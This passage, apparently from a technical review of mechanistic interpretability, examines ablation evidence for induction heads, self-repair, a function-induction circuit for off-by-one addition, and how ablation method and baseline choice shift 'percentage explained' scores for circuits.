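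Wang also removed two directions from the residual stream, which is much less than a group of heads. To choose them, Wang added up how strongly every head reads from and writes to each possible direction, took the ten with the highest totals, and kept the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Wang then replaced the residual stream x with x − VVᵀx before every layer and before the output, where V is the matrix with the two directions as its columns. This leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged.

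This removed between 82% and 96% of the induction gain in six models, the largest of which, Pythia 6.9B, has 4,096 dimensions. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. (Wang excluded GPT-Neo because random deletions there already removed 60–98%.)

| Model | Gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 nats |
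| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 nats |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% | 8.1 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 nats |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 nats |

A rise of 8 nats in the right-hand column makes the correct token about 3,000 times less likely. The Pythia models lose induction because they lose nearly all their ability to predict text, so Wang's term "induction-critical" is misleading for their two directions. The GPT-2 results are more informative. In GPT-2 small, removing the top two directions of the model's activations eliminated about as much of the gain (87.4%) as removing Wang's pair, but it added 7.0 nats to the loss on ordinary text, far more than removing Wang's pair did.

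GPT-2 keeps its position codes in the residual stream, so deleting the positional directions would break any head that attends by position. A previous-token head couldn't find the token on its left, and pointer arithmetic would fail too. The deletion therefore can't distinguish between the possible mechanisms.

### Removing fewer heads

If previous-token heads feed the induction heads, removing enough of them should stop induction even when the induction heads are untouched. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In each model, Xu zeroed the outputs of the eight or nine heads that attend mainly to the previous token and give it at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B once and ending with A. The model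 is right if its top prediction is B.

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.30% |

The direction of the effect is what the standard explanation predicts, but accuracy was already very low. When intact, OLMo gets 20 of the 2,000 sequences right, and the other two models get 81 and 96. Almost any disturbance to a model could eliminate correct answers this fragile.

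Xu's controls are inconclusive because the reported figures probably belong to another experiment. Xu reports accuracies of 4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30% after removing random heads, and by these figures the random heads in OLMoE also account for most of the drop. But Xu gives the same three figures for a separate, smaller experiment that removed three or four induction heads. Controls that removed eight or nine heads in other layers should have given different results.

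Removing random heads can also have large effects. In Pythia 1B, removing each of nine random sets of heads, matched to a list of 11 induction heads, gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36.05%, the highest being about nine times the intact model's accuracy. Something in the intact model apparently suppresses the right answer on this test, and an ablation can disrupt that suppression as easily as it can disrupt induction.

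Differences in models and tests may explain why Xu's results for induction heads appear to contradict Wang's. In Xu's test, removing the three most selective induction heads from Pythia 1B reduces accuracy to 0.25%, and removing 11 from Pythia 410M reduces it from 3.7% to zero. In Wang's test, removing five from GPT-2 medium has little effect. Accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it reaches zero as soon as B falls to second place, even though most of the gain Wang measures could remain. The models in Xu's test also start with accuracy close to zero.

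In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and compared the effect on a copying task with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia 160M, smaller but still larger than for any random head in Pythia 410M, and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. All of these models had a head with an induction score of at least 0.87 out of 1, so a head can score close to the maximum even when removing it has little effect on copying.

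Removing the MLP from the same layer lowered the copying score at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia 70M, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. This doesn't show that the MLP is an induction component, because an MLP is a much larger part of the model than one head, and zeroing its output disrupts every later layer. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction heads are causally involved in copying, and doesn't claim that attention matters more than MLPs.

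### Self-repair

Removing a head may have a weak effect because the head does little, but there are at least two other possible causes. The first doesn't require any other part of the model to change. Suppose that the log-odds of the correct token would be −3 without any induction heads, and that each of two heads adds 6. With neither head, the loss is 3.05 nats. With one, the log-odds are 3 and the loss is 0.05 nats, and with both, the log-odds are 9 and the loss is almost zero. The two heads contribute equally to the log-odds, but removing only one barely raises the loss because the other is enough to give the correct token a high probability.

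In the second, later components change their output in a way that compensates for the ablated part, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads. They first calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through any later component. They then replaced the head's output with its output from another text and measured how much the logit changed. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

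Many heads in the later layers of models from Pythia 160M to Llama 7B showed self-repair on ordinary text. The repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeds the original effect, so the model does better without the head. A fixed correction, such as adding back 70% to every ablation score, would therefore not work.

Some of the repair comes from a part of the model that researchers often ignore. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that supports the correct token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component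 changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor has offset more than half of the head's effect, even though no other head or neuron has compensated for it.

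Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. When a head's output is removed, these neurons cancel less. Only a few neurons do this on any one prompt, and they differ between prompts.

The results also depend on the ablation method. In one head of Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, replacing the head's output with output from another text shrank the divisor in 91% of cases. Replacing it with the head's average shrank the divisor in 99% of cases, and replacing it with zero did so in every case. Xu and Saldaña Ulloa both set heads to zero. Wang used averages because later layers depend on a head's average output, and setting the head to zero removes that average too, which can cause damage unrelated to the head's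 function.

Self-repair generally makes a head look less necessary than it is. The 60.8% for GPT-2 small's five induction heads may therefore understate what they do in the intact model, and the 4.7% for GPT-2 medium may understate it by much more. Freezing a whole group also freezes any members that would have compensated for the others, which is another possible reason why the thirty heads have a larger effect together than the sum of their individual effects. The induction gain can't separate repair from what the other heads were already contributing. That would require comparing those heads' outputs before and after the ablation.

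### Short and long matches

Heads that look redundant may also do slightly different things. Some could respond to a single matching token, and others only to the longer matches that Redwood Research's experiments suggested.

The two tests on random tokens also give some evidence that heads match more than the current token. Both use inputs of about 256 tokens, but Xu's repeats a single token and Wang's repeats a block of 128. A head that matched only the current token should do about equally well on both. Yet Pythia 1B gets 4% of the answers right on Xu's test, while Pythia 2.8B gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 66% on Wang's. The models are different sizes and the measures differ, so this is only suggestive, but size alone seems unlikely to explain such a gap. Longer matches are one good explanation. Another is that a long repeated block lets the model detect the repetition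 and rely more on copying.

Neither test can distinguish heads by how many consecutive tokens they match. In a block of 128 random tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, the chance that a given token appears a second time is about 0.25%. One matching token is therefore almost always enough to identify the right position, and a head that requires three will usually attend to the same position as a head that requires one. In ordinary text, a word like "the" may have dozens of earlier copies followed by different words, and the model can only tell which copy to follow from the preceding words. Two heads that are interchangeable on random tokens might therefore behave quite differently on ordinary text.

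## Off-by-one addition: extending the explanation from tokens to functions

An ordinary induction head can only promote a token that is already in the text. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) argues that language models use a similar arrangement of heads to pick up an operation, such as adding one, and apply it to a new number. If this is right, the induction explanation also covers some few-shot learning that copying can't produce.

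### The task

A typical prompt reads 4+3=8, 3+2=6, 6+0=7, 3+3=7, 1+0=, with each sum on its own line. Every answer is one too high, so the model should continue with 2. If it adds normally, it will answer 1.

Ye and colleagues tested six models: Llama-2, Mistral-v0.1 and Qwen-2.5 (about 7 billion parameters each), Llama-3 (8 billion), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). The researchers used 100 test sums, each with up to 32 examples, and numbers from 0 to 999. The correct answer never appeared among the earlier answers, so the model couldn't copy it. All six models got some of the sums right and did better with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight. One example can be enough. In slides about the same work, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) show Llama-3 completing "2+2=" with 5 after reading "1+1=3".

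Gemma-2 and Mistral did better when the correct answer did appear earlier, so they probably copy as well when they can.

### Finding the heads

Most of the analysis concerns Gemma-2, which has 42 layers with 16 heads each, and uses numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers ran the model on an off-by-one prompt (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=) and on a matching ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=). Using path patching, they replaced one head's contribution to the off-by-one run with its contribution to the ordinary run, and measured how far the output shifted from 7 towards 6. On their scale, 0% means no change, and −100% means that the output now favours 6 as strongly as it does on the ordinary prompt.

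Ten heads have a direct effect of more than 2% on the output. Four of these are in the last two layers and attend mainly to the current token and the marker that opens the text. The other six attend from the final "=" to the answers in the earlier examples. The strongest of them, head 39.7, has an effect of −27%. The researchers then looked for heads that affect the values of these six and found eight that attend from an example's answer back to the "=" before it. The circuit therefore has 18 of the model's 672 heads.

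To save computation, they ran this search with four examples per prompt, although Gemma-2 gets only 33% of the sums right with that many. They evaluated the circuit with 16 examples per prompt, which raises Gemma-2's accuracy to 86%.

### Comparing the two mechanisms

Ye and colleagues propose the following account:

1. At each "=", earlier layers compute the ordinary sum, such as 2 after "1+1=".
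2. At the answer that follows, the eight previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and record that the answer, 3, is not the expected one.
3. At the final "=", the six "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers, pick up this record and write "+1".
4. The last four heads, which they call consolidation heads, weigh 6 against 7.

Some independent evidence supports the first step. When the researchers converted the residual stream to logits after every layer, the results for the two prompts diverged notably only after layer 25, so the model seems to compute the ordinary sum first and adjust it later.

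| | Token induction | Off-by-one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated token [A] | "urs" | "=" |
| Token after it, [B] | "ley" | an earlier answer |
| Earlier head attends | from [B] back to [A] | from [B] back to [A] |
| Earlier head passes on | which token [A] is | that [B] differs from the expected sum |
| Route into the later head | key | value |
| Later head attends | from the last [A] to [B] | from the last [A] to [B] |
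| Later head promotes | [B] | the expected sum plus one |

The attention patterns match the standard explanation of induction heads well, but the rest of the explanation applies only by analogy. The standard explanation involves only K-composition, while here the later heads copy the previous-token heads' output through their values, which is V-composition.

Ordinary K-composition may also be present, but this experiment would not have detected it. Both prompts have "=" in the same places, so a head that only marks which tokens follow an "=" produces the same output in both runs, and replacing one output with the other has no effect.

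Attending to the previous token is also not enough to explain how a "previous-token head" detects a wrong answer. In the first example, the two prompts are identical up to and including the "=", so the residual stream there is identical too. A head that attended only to that "=" would write the same vector whether the answer was 2 or 3. To record the discrepancy, the head must also read the answer, or attend differently when the answer is wrong. Ye and colleagues leave the heads' QK and OV circuits to future work, so how the heads make the comparison is unknown.

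One of the six function induction heads, 25.13, doesn't fit the proposed circuit. It is in layer 25, and the earliest of the eight previous-token heads is in layer 29, so none of them can supply its input.

### Removing the heads

The main ablation replaces the six function induction heads' outputs with their outputs on the matching ordinary prompt. Accuracy on off-by-one addition falls from 86% to 0%, and the model gives the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads has little effect, but doing it to the previous-token heads also restores ordinary addition almost completely.

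Zero ablation and mean ablation of the six heads give the same result, 0% and 100%. The agreement with zero ablation is the more informative, because the other two methods insert material from ordinary addition, which might itself push the model towards the ordinary sum. Zeros contain no such information, so ordinary addition does seem to be what the model falls back on without these heads. (Accuracies of 0% and 100% can't reveal smaller differences between the methods.)

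The researchers found similar groups of heads in Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral, although Mistral's consolidation heads were weaker and less typical. Removing the function induction heads returned all three models to ordinary addition.

### What the heads write

Ye and colleagues tested whether the heads write "+1" by adding the heads' outputs to the model's computation on a different kind of prompt, such as "2=2, 3=". The natural continuation is 3, but an added "+1" should make 4 more likely.

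No single head produces the full effect. For an input x, head 39.7 promotes x + 1, and head 32.1 promotes every digit greater than x. Among three weaker heads that had missed the 2% cutoff, head 28.6 suppresses x − 1 and head 24.9 suppresses x. Together, all nine heads favour x + 1. The promoted digit changes with the number in the new prompt, which is good evidence that the heads carry an operation. In Llama-2, which gets only 6% of these sums right, the combined effect is closer to x + 2.

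When the examples were off by −2, −1 or 2 instead, the effects of some heads changed to match, while heads 32.1 and 24.9 still suppressed x. The heads also contribute to ordinary addition, where together they promote x and suppress x − 1. The consolidation heads counteract the others by promoting x and suppressing x + 1. Ye and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

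*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced three formal tests for a circuit C within a model M, using as its example the 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. F(C) is the average of the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, with every head outside C mean-ablated. F(M) is the same average for the full model. The symbol ∖ means "without".

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The circuit should perform about as well as the model.
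- Completeness requires |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| to be small for every subset K of C. The circuit and the model should respond alike when both lose the same heads.
- Minimality requires that, for every head v in C, some subset K of the other heads makes |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| large. Every head should matter once its substitutes are gone.

Testing for completeness detects redundancy that testing for faithfulness misses. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough. A circuit with only one copy is faithful. But if K is that copy, removing K from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, while the model still works using the other copy, so the circuit is incomplete.

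For the 26 heads, F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that favour the wrong name, has a gap of 0.1, so it is more faithful, but it is easier to prove incomplete. There are too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a search to make the circuit look bad. The 26-head circuit passed the first two tests but failed the third, with a gap of up to 3.09. Every head met the minimality test, though the smallest effects were only about 1% of F(M).

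### The off-by-one circuit's scores

Ye and colleagues define F as the logit of the ordinary sum minus the logit of the off-by-one answer, so a negative value on off-by-one prompts means success. The full model scores 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. The 18-head circuit scores 0.56 on off-by-one prompts, so on average it still gives the ordinary sum a higher logit.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the usual percentage for the name task, which is F(C) / F(M) × 100. Here it would be 0.56 / −1.26, or −44%. Ye and colleagues instead measure from the model's score on ordinary prompts:

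(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

The change is reasonable, because the aim is to explain the added one, not the addition. It makes the score a fraction recovered, with ordinary addition as the 0% baseline. On this scale, F changes sign only at 85%, so 78.4% does not mean that the circuit usually gets the answer right, though a reader could easily take it that way.

The researchers then tried adding each remaining head to the circuit and found seven that changed the score by more than 1.5 percentage points. The last two values of F in the table are calculated from the rounded scores the researchers report.

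| Circuit | Score | F |
|---|---|---|
| Original 18 heads | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| With the six heads that raise the score | 89% | −0.33 |
| With all seven heads | 82% | 0.26 |

Only the middle version favours the off-by-one answer on average. It leaves out head 36.6, which lowers the score but attends like a function induction head. Choosing heads because they raise the score also guarantees a better score, so the 89% is weaker evidence than it looks.

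Ye and colleagues call the circuit partially complete. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, the full model usually favoured the off-by-one answer slightly more than the circuit did, as one would expect if the circuit is missing some heads. Removing all the function induction heads, or all the previous-token heads, made both revert to ordinary addition. Every head passed the minimality test with an effect above 2%, though the researchers chose the subsets for this test by hand. The circuit contains no MLPs, but a separate patching experiment suggested that they matter too, possibly by adding the one.

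### Other tasks

If the heads carry a general shift, removing them should also affect other tasks that change a familiar answer by a fixed amount. Ye and colleagues tested off-by-two addition, multiple-choice questions with the answer letter moved forward by one, a Caesar cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later, and addition in base 8. In all four, replacing the six heads' outputs greatly reduced accuracy on the altered task and raised accuracy on the familiar one.

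The six heads are only part of the mechanism for letters. With them removed, accuracy was still 12% on the shifted questions and 36% on the cipher. Removing the three weaker heads as well reduced both to about zero, so those three may specialise in letters.

The base-8 results show how limited the shift is. Sometimes the base-8 answer looks the same as the ordinary one (60+16=76), sometimes both digits must change (13+35=50 instead of 48), and sometimes only the last digit must change (25+16=43 instead of 41). With 32 examples in the prompt and 100 test sums of each kind, Gemma-2 wrongly changed 7 answers of the first kind, and made the right change in only 16 of the second and 14 of the third. Without the six heads it never changed a digit, so both the correct and the mistaken changes depended on them. The model seems to apply a rough shift without having learned when base 8 requires it.

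In a small experiment, Ye and colleagues failed to reproduce the ability in models trained from scratch. A three-layer transformer trained equally on both tasks got 54% of ordinary additions and 42% of off-by-one additions right, roughly what it would get by ignoring the examples and guessing which task it had. Adding layers and changing the mixture did not help, so nobody can yet study how this mechanism forms, as Singh and colleagues did for ordinary induction.

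### What the name predicts

The definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* requires an induction head to copy. The function induction heads attend to earlier answers but promote a different number, so their behaviour on this task doesn't qualify them as induction heads. Ye and colleagues defend the name by treating copying as the simplest case, in which the induced function always returns [B], and adding one as the next simplest.

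Function induction heads could loosely be called function-vector heads, because both write a representation of the task. In Llama-2, however, the ten strongest function-vector heads from earlier work are all before layer 20, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. The earlier work used simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital, which might explain the difference. Removing the known function-vector heads would therefore have missed the function induction heads.

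The word "induction" implies that the later heads depend on an earlier group of heads, which attends from each answer to the token before it, whereas "function vector" doesn't imply this. Ablating the previous-token heads supports the claim, as does finding such heads in three more models. But the researchers chose the name after seeing the pattern in Gemma-2, so only the results from the other models test the claim.

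A stricter test would measure the later heads' prefix matching on repeated random tokens, which involve no arithmetic. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports this test for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Several heads with a strong effect on few-shot tasks attended to the examples' answers but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens. A head that attends to earlier answers is therefore not necessarily an induction head, and the function induction heads could also fail this test.

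Changing the separator would test the same claim on the task itself. If half the examples used an arrow instead of "=", heads that match the preceding token should attend more to the examples with the same separator as the final sum, while heads that recognise answers by their role should attend to both kinds equally. If the two kinds also had different offsets, the model's answer would show which kind it had used.

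Ye and colleagues claim only to have found one case of function induction, in tasks where the second step is a shift. The abstract of the version published at the 2026 ICLR conference, *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, is also worded more cautiously than the preprint's. It describes a mechanism that "resembles" induction heads and is named for that resemblance.

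## What a percentage explained means: comparing the scores

The studies described so far report scores between 28% and 98%. These scores can't be compared directly, because the researchers used different data, removed different parts of their models and defined 0% differently.

| Behaviour | Data | What the researchers replaced | What 0% means | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, causal scrubbing | Web text, selected tokens | Whatever the explanation leaves out of two heads' inputs | Both heads run on another text | 35% to 89% |
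| Induction, path patching | Web text, all tokens | The same | The same, but compared token by token | 28.2% to 73.5% |
| Checking brackets | Random strings of brackets | Everything outside the explanation | Correct answers shuffled | 72% |
| Matching a label to a picture | Five-token sequences | Seven of the eight second-layer heads | No answer correct | 98.0% |
| Repeating random tokens, GPT-2 small | 128 random tokens, twice | The 30 named heads | No copying lost | 94.7% |
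| Off-by-one addition, Gemma-2 | Sums with 16 examples | Heads outside an 18-head circuit | Ordinary addition | 78.4% |
| Choosing between two names, GPT-2 small | Template sentences | Heads outside a 26-head circuit | No preference for either name | 87% |

The 94.7% measures necessity, since it is the share of the copying that disappears, while the other scores measure sufficiency. The 98.0% for the strongest head in Singh and colleagues' labelling model is plain accuracy, and choosing at random between the two labels in the sequence already gives 50%. On a scale where chance is 0%, that head would score 96%. A weaker head's score would fall much further, from 76.5% to 53%.

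Even two scores from the same paper sometimes cannot be ranked. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100 and the model usually continues with a larger one. They patched in the same prompt with a different number and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Keeping the real input to two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and keeping it for eight recovered 98.0%. Their best explanation of induction, in a network with only 16 heads, scored 73.5%.

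But the researchers didn't understand GPT-2 small better than their two-layer model. The two prompts differ only in the number, so the swap leaves most of the model's processing of the sentence unchanged, including its prediction that a number should come next. The eight-head explanation also doesn't cover what the heads do with the number.

### Where to put zero

The choice of baseline can change a score more than any improvement to the explanation. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the standard explanation's 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.1945, between 0.213 with the induction heads resampled and 0.160 for the intact model:

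(0.213 − 0.1945) / (0.213 − 0.160) = 35%

Suppose 0% were instead the loss with shuffled answers, as in Redwood Research's appendix, and assume for illustration that this loss would be 8.0 nats. The experiment and its result stay the same, but the score becomes

(8.0 − 0.1945) / (8.0 − 0.160) = 99.6%

On this scale, the model with both induction heads resampled scores 99.3%, so every explanation, from the worst to the best, would score between 99.3% and 100%.

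The two baselines suit different questions. Redwood Research chose the shuffled baseline for explanations of why a model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no idea how the model works could still claim that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and the shuffled loss is the loss we would expect if that were true. The induction experiments test a narrower explanation, of how two particular heads do their job. The other fourteen heads keep their real inputs throughout, apart from what the first layer sends to the induction heads. With the shuffled baseline, the explanation would get credit for everything those fourteen heads contribute, although it doesn't cover how they predict text.

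Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about the same problem. If a model is usually right and very confident, giving it the wrong input produces a very large loss, and even a poor explanation recovers nearly 100% of it. They suggest a better zero point in such cases would be the loss from giving every answer the same probability, or from guessing according to how common each answer is.

### A score of 72% that loses to a constant guess

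Redwood Research's intact bracket classifier has a loss of 0.0003 nats on random strings, and shuffling the correct answers raises the loss to 4.30. The most detailed explanation has a loss of 1.22, which gives the 72% score that Redwood reported.

About 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed model's loss. On Redwood's scale, this program would score 87%. If 0% on the scale were set at the program's loss instead, the explanation would score −113%. Two of Redwood's less detailed explanations, which scored 93% and 88%, do beat the program, the second only narrowly.

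The researchers pointed this out themselves in a comment after publication and said they should have included the comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful because the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence. The numbers partly support this defence. Shuffled answers are wrong 39% of the time and have an average loss of 4.30 nats, so a typical confident mistake has a loss of about 11 nats. A scrubbed model that was right 90% of the time and kept that confidence would have an average loss of about 1.1 nats, much worse than that of the constant guess, even though the constant guess is right only 74% of the time.

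The researchers expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess if its outputs were rescaled so that its confidence better matched its accuracy. In the example just given, reporting 90% confidence every time would reduce the loss from 1.1 to 0.33. This seems a fair reply, but in making it the researchers also concede that the original percentage mixes how often the scrubbed model is wrong with how confident it is when wrong. Another commenter had no objection in principle to studying such results, but thought nobody else should be expected to care about them without a very thorough justification.

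### Explained variance

"Percentage explained" sounds like explained variance, the statistic from regression, but none of the scores in the table is one. For a set of values yₖ with mean ȳ, and an explanation that predicts ŷₖ, the definition is

explained variance = 1 − Σ (yₖ − ŷₖ)² / Σ (yₖ − ȳ)²

The quantities being predicted can be anything inside the model, such as attention scores or the entries of a head's output. Predicting their mean every time scores 0%, and perfect prediction scores 100%.

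The proportion explained in path patching has the same form, but it uses absolute errors instead of squared ones and a damaged model instead of a constant prediction as the baseline. If every error is half the baseline error, the proportion explained is 50%, and squaring the errors alone raises it to 1 − (½)² = 75%.

A high explained variance doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives. Consider an induction head reading a text of 300 tokens, where the one matching position has an attention score of 8 and the other 299 have a score of 0. The match receives

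e⁸ / (e⁸ + 299) = 0.91

of the attention. Now take an explanation that finds the right position but predicts a score of only 4 there, and 0 everywhere else. Its squared errors sum to 16. The squared distances of the real scores from their mean sum to about 63.8, so the explained variance is 1 − 16/63.8, or 75%. With the predicted scores, however, the match receives only

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 299) = 0.15

of the attention. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so halving the highest one almost eliminates its lead over 299 competitors.

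If attending fully to the match would add 4 to the correct token's logit, and the rest of the model gives this token a probability of 10%, the real head raises that probability to about 81%. Using the predicted scores instead raises it to only 17%. The loss is 2.30 nats without the head, 0.21 with the real head, and 1.77 with the predicted scores. An explanation of 75% of the variance in the scores therefore recovers only 26% of the head's reduction in loss.

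An explanation can also recover all of the loss while having a low explained variance. Adding the same number to all of a query's attention scores leaves the attention unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Suppose the head reads a second text in which the match scores 28 and the other 299 positions score 20. It attends exactly as it did in the first text. An explanation that predicts 8 and 0 for both texts gets every attention weight right and recovers 100% of the loss, but its explained variance over the two texts is about −100%, because it misses the 20-point difference between them, which has no effect on the output.

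A head's output can also contain irrelevant variance. If 90% of the variance lies in directions that no later part of the model uses, an explanation that captures only the rest explains 10% of the variance but can still recover all of the loss.

Researchers can guard against both failures by measuring both the reconstruction error and its effect on the model's output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where they trained a simplified model to mirror an ordinary one. Small translation layers convert each model's activations into the other's. One part of the training objective penalises differences between the translated activations and the real ones, using a normalised squared error that is closely related to explained variance. Another part penalises changes in the final output probabilities when a run starts in one model,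 has its activations translated partway through and finishes in the other. This second part presumably catches errors that are small but still affect later layers.

For induction heads, explained variance would be most useful for finding which part of an explanation fails, such as its prediction of the attention scores or of the values. Explained variance can't replace a test of behaviour, because it weights each part of an activation by its size and not by its effect on behaviour.

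### What to put in place of an activation

A baseline also depends on how the experimenter removes information. Redwood Research argues for resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on a random other text. This tests the claim that the output carries no information relevant to the task, though it may need to stay within its usual range. Redwood considers this a more reasonable meaning of "the component doesn't matter" than the claim that the model never uses the component at all. One could test that stricter claim by replacing the output with enormous numbers, but almost any model would break.

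Redwood Research's appendix gives three reasons against using zeros or averages instead. The first is that they can give later layers an input that never occurs in normal use. For example, each position code described earlier is a point on a circle, and the average of points spread evenly around a circle is its centre, which isn't the code for any position.

Second, such an unfamiliar input can raise or lower the measured performance. Redwood's example is a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when one module's output is set to its average. If the model's guesses on the data are already too high, averaging the module's output makes them worse, and the module seems important. If the guesses are too low, averaging improves them, and the module seems harmful. In both cases the module might do nothing useful on that data.

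The third reason is that a constant removes variation that other components respond to. Suppose a model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but was trained with random parts switched off and has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so M2 appears unimportant. Resampling M2 gives the model a normal-looking but wrong signal, so M3 stays off and performance falls. Redwood admits that this example is somewhat unrealistic, though it resembles the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda later measured in language models.

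These are good arguments, but they understate a drawback of resampling, which is that it inserts false information as well as removing information. If a previous-token head's output at some position is taken from another text, it may record that the previous token was "urs" when it was not, and the induction head will then attend strongly to the wrong place. An average contains no specific false record of this kind. A lower score under resampling can therefore reflect both what the explanation omits and the errors that misleading replacements cause.

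Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest model, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They froze every deleted part at its average value over the pretraining data.

The strictness of mean ablation depends on the data used for the average. An average over sentences about people and shops retains the fact that a name should come next, because this is true of every sentence. An average over all kinds of Python code retains much less about any single task, so a circuit has to include more of the machinery that recognises the task. Averaging over varied code is therefore stricter than the usual form of mean ablation, but it still doesn't test whether the circuit would work if the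 deleted parts sent misleading signals.

They reported how many connections a circuit needed to reach a fixed loss of 0.15 nats, rather than what percentage of the loss a given explanation recovered. Guessing between two possible answers gives a loss of 0.69, so 0.15 is a fairly demanding target. At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating these circuits while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits also passed a test of necessity.

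The best evidence for one circuit is a successful prediction rather than a score. The circuit determines how to close a list in Python by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. This average gets smaller as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, even with no parts removed, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Buck Shlegeris had recommended this kind of check when he lost confidence in Redwood Research's numbers. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. He compared this with training language models to predict web text but judging them by whether their answers are useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raise the same question about their own score and leave it open.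 None of the induction percentages comes with evidence of how high it must be for the explanation to be good enough for such a task.

### How far the score can move

In 2024, Miller and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for a single explanation. They list six decisions behind any ablation score:

- the size of the units, such as whole layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output, one connection between two components, or a whole path through the model
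- what to put in its place
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to change the named parts or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same decisions.

The main test case was the 26-head circuit for choosing names, which originally scored 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and changing every token position gave lower scores than changing only the positions the circuit leaves out. Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Some combinations of these methods gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, even though the model, circuit and task were the same.

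*Interpretability in the Wild* described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but tested it by replacing whole heads. The most direct test of that description is to replace the connections at those positions, and when Miller and colleagues did this, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the connections it leaves out must normally weaken that effect. A researcher who had seen this score at the start might have looked for those connections and ended up with a different circuit.

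Smaller details also affected the score. It was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for") than when the other name did. It also rose steadily with the number of texts used to compute the averages. The original study had used about seven per sentence template.

The percentage also depends on whether averaging or division comes first. Suppose the full model rates the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores by dividing first. The middle half of their scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage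 points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

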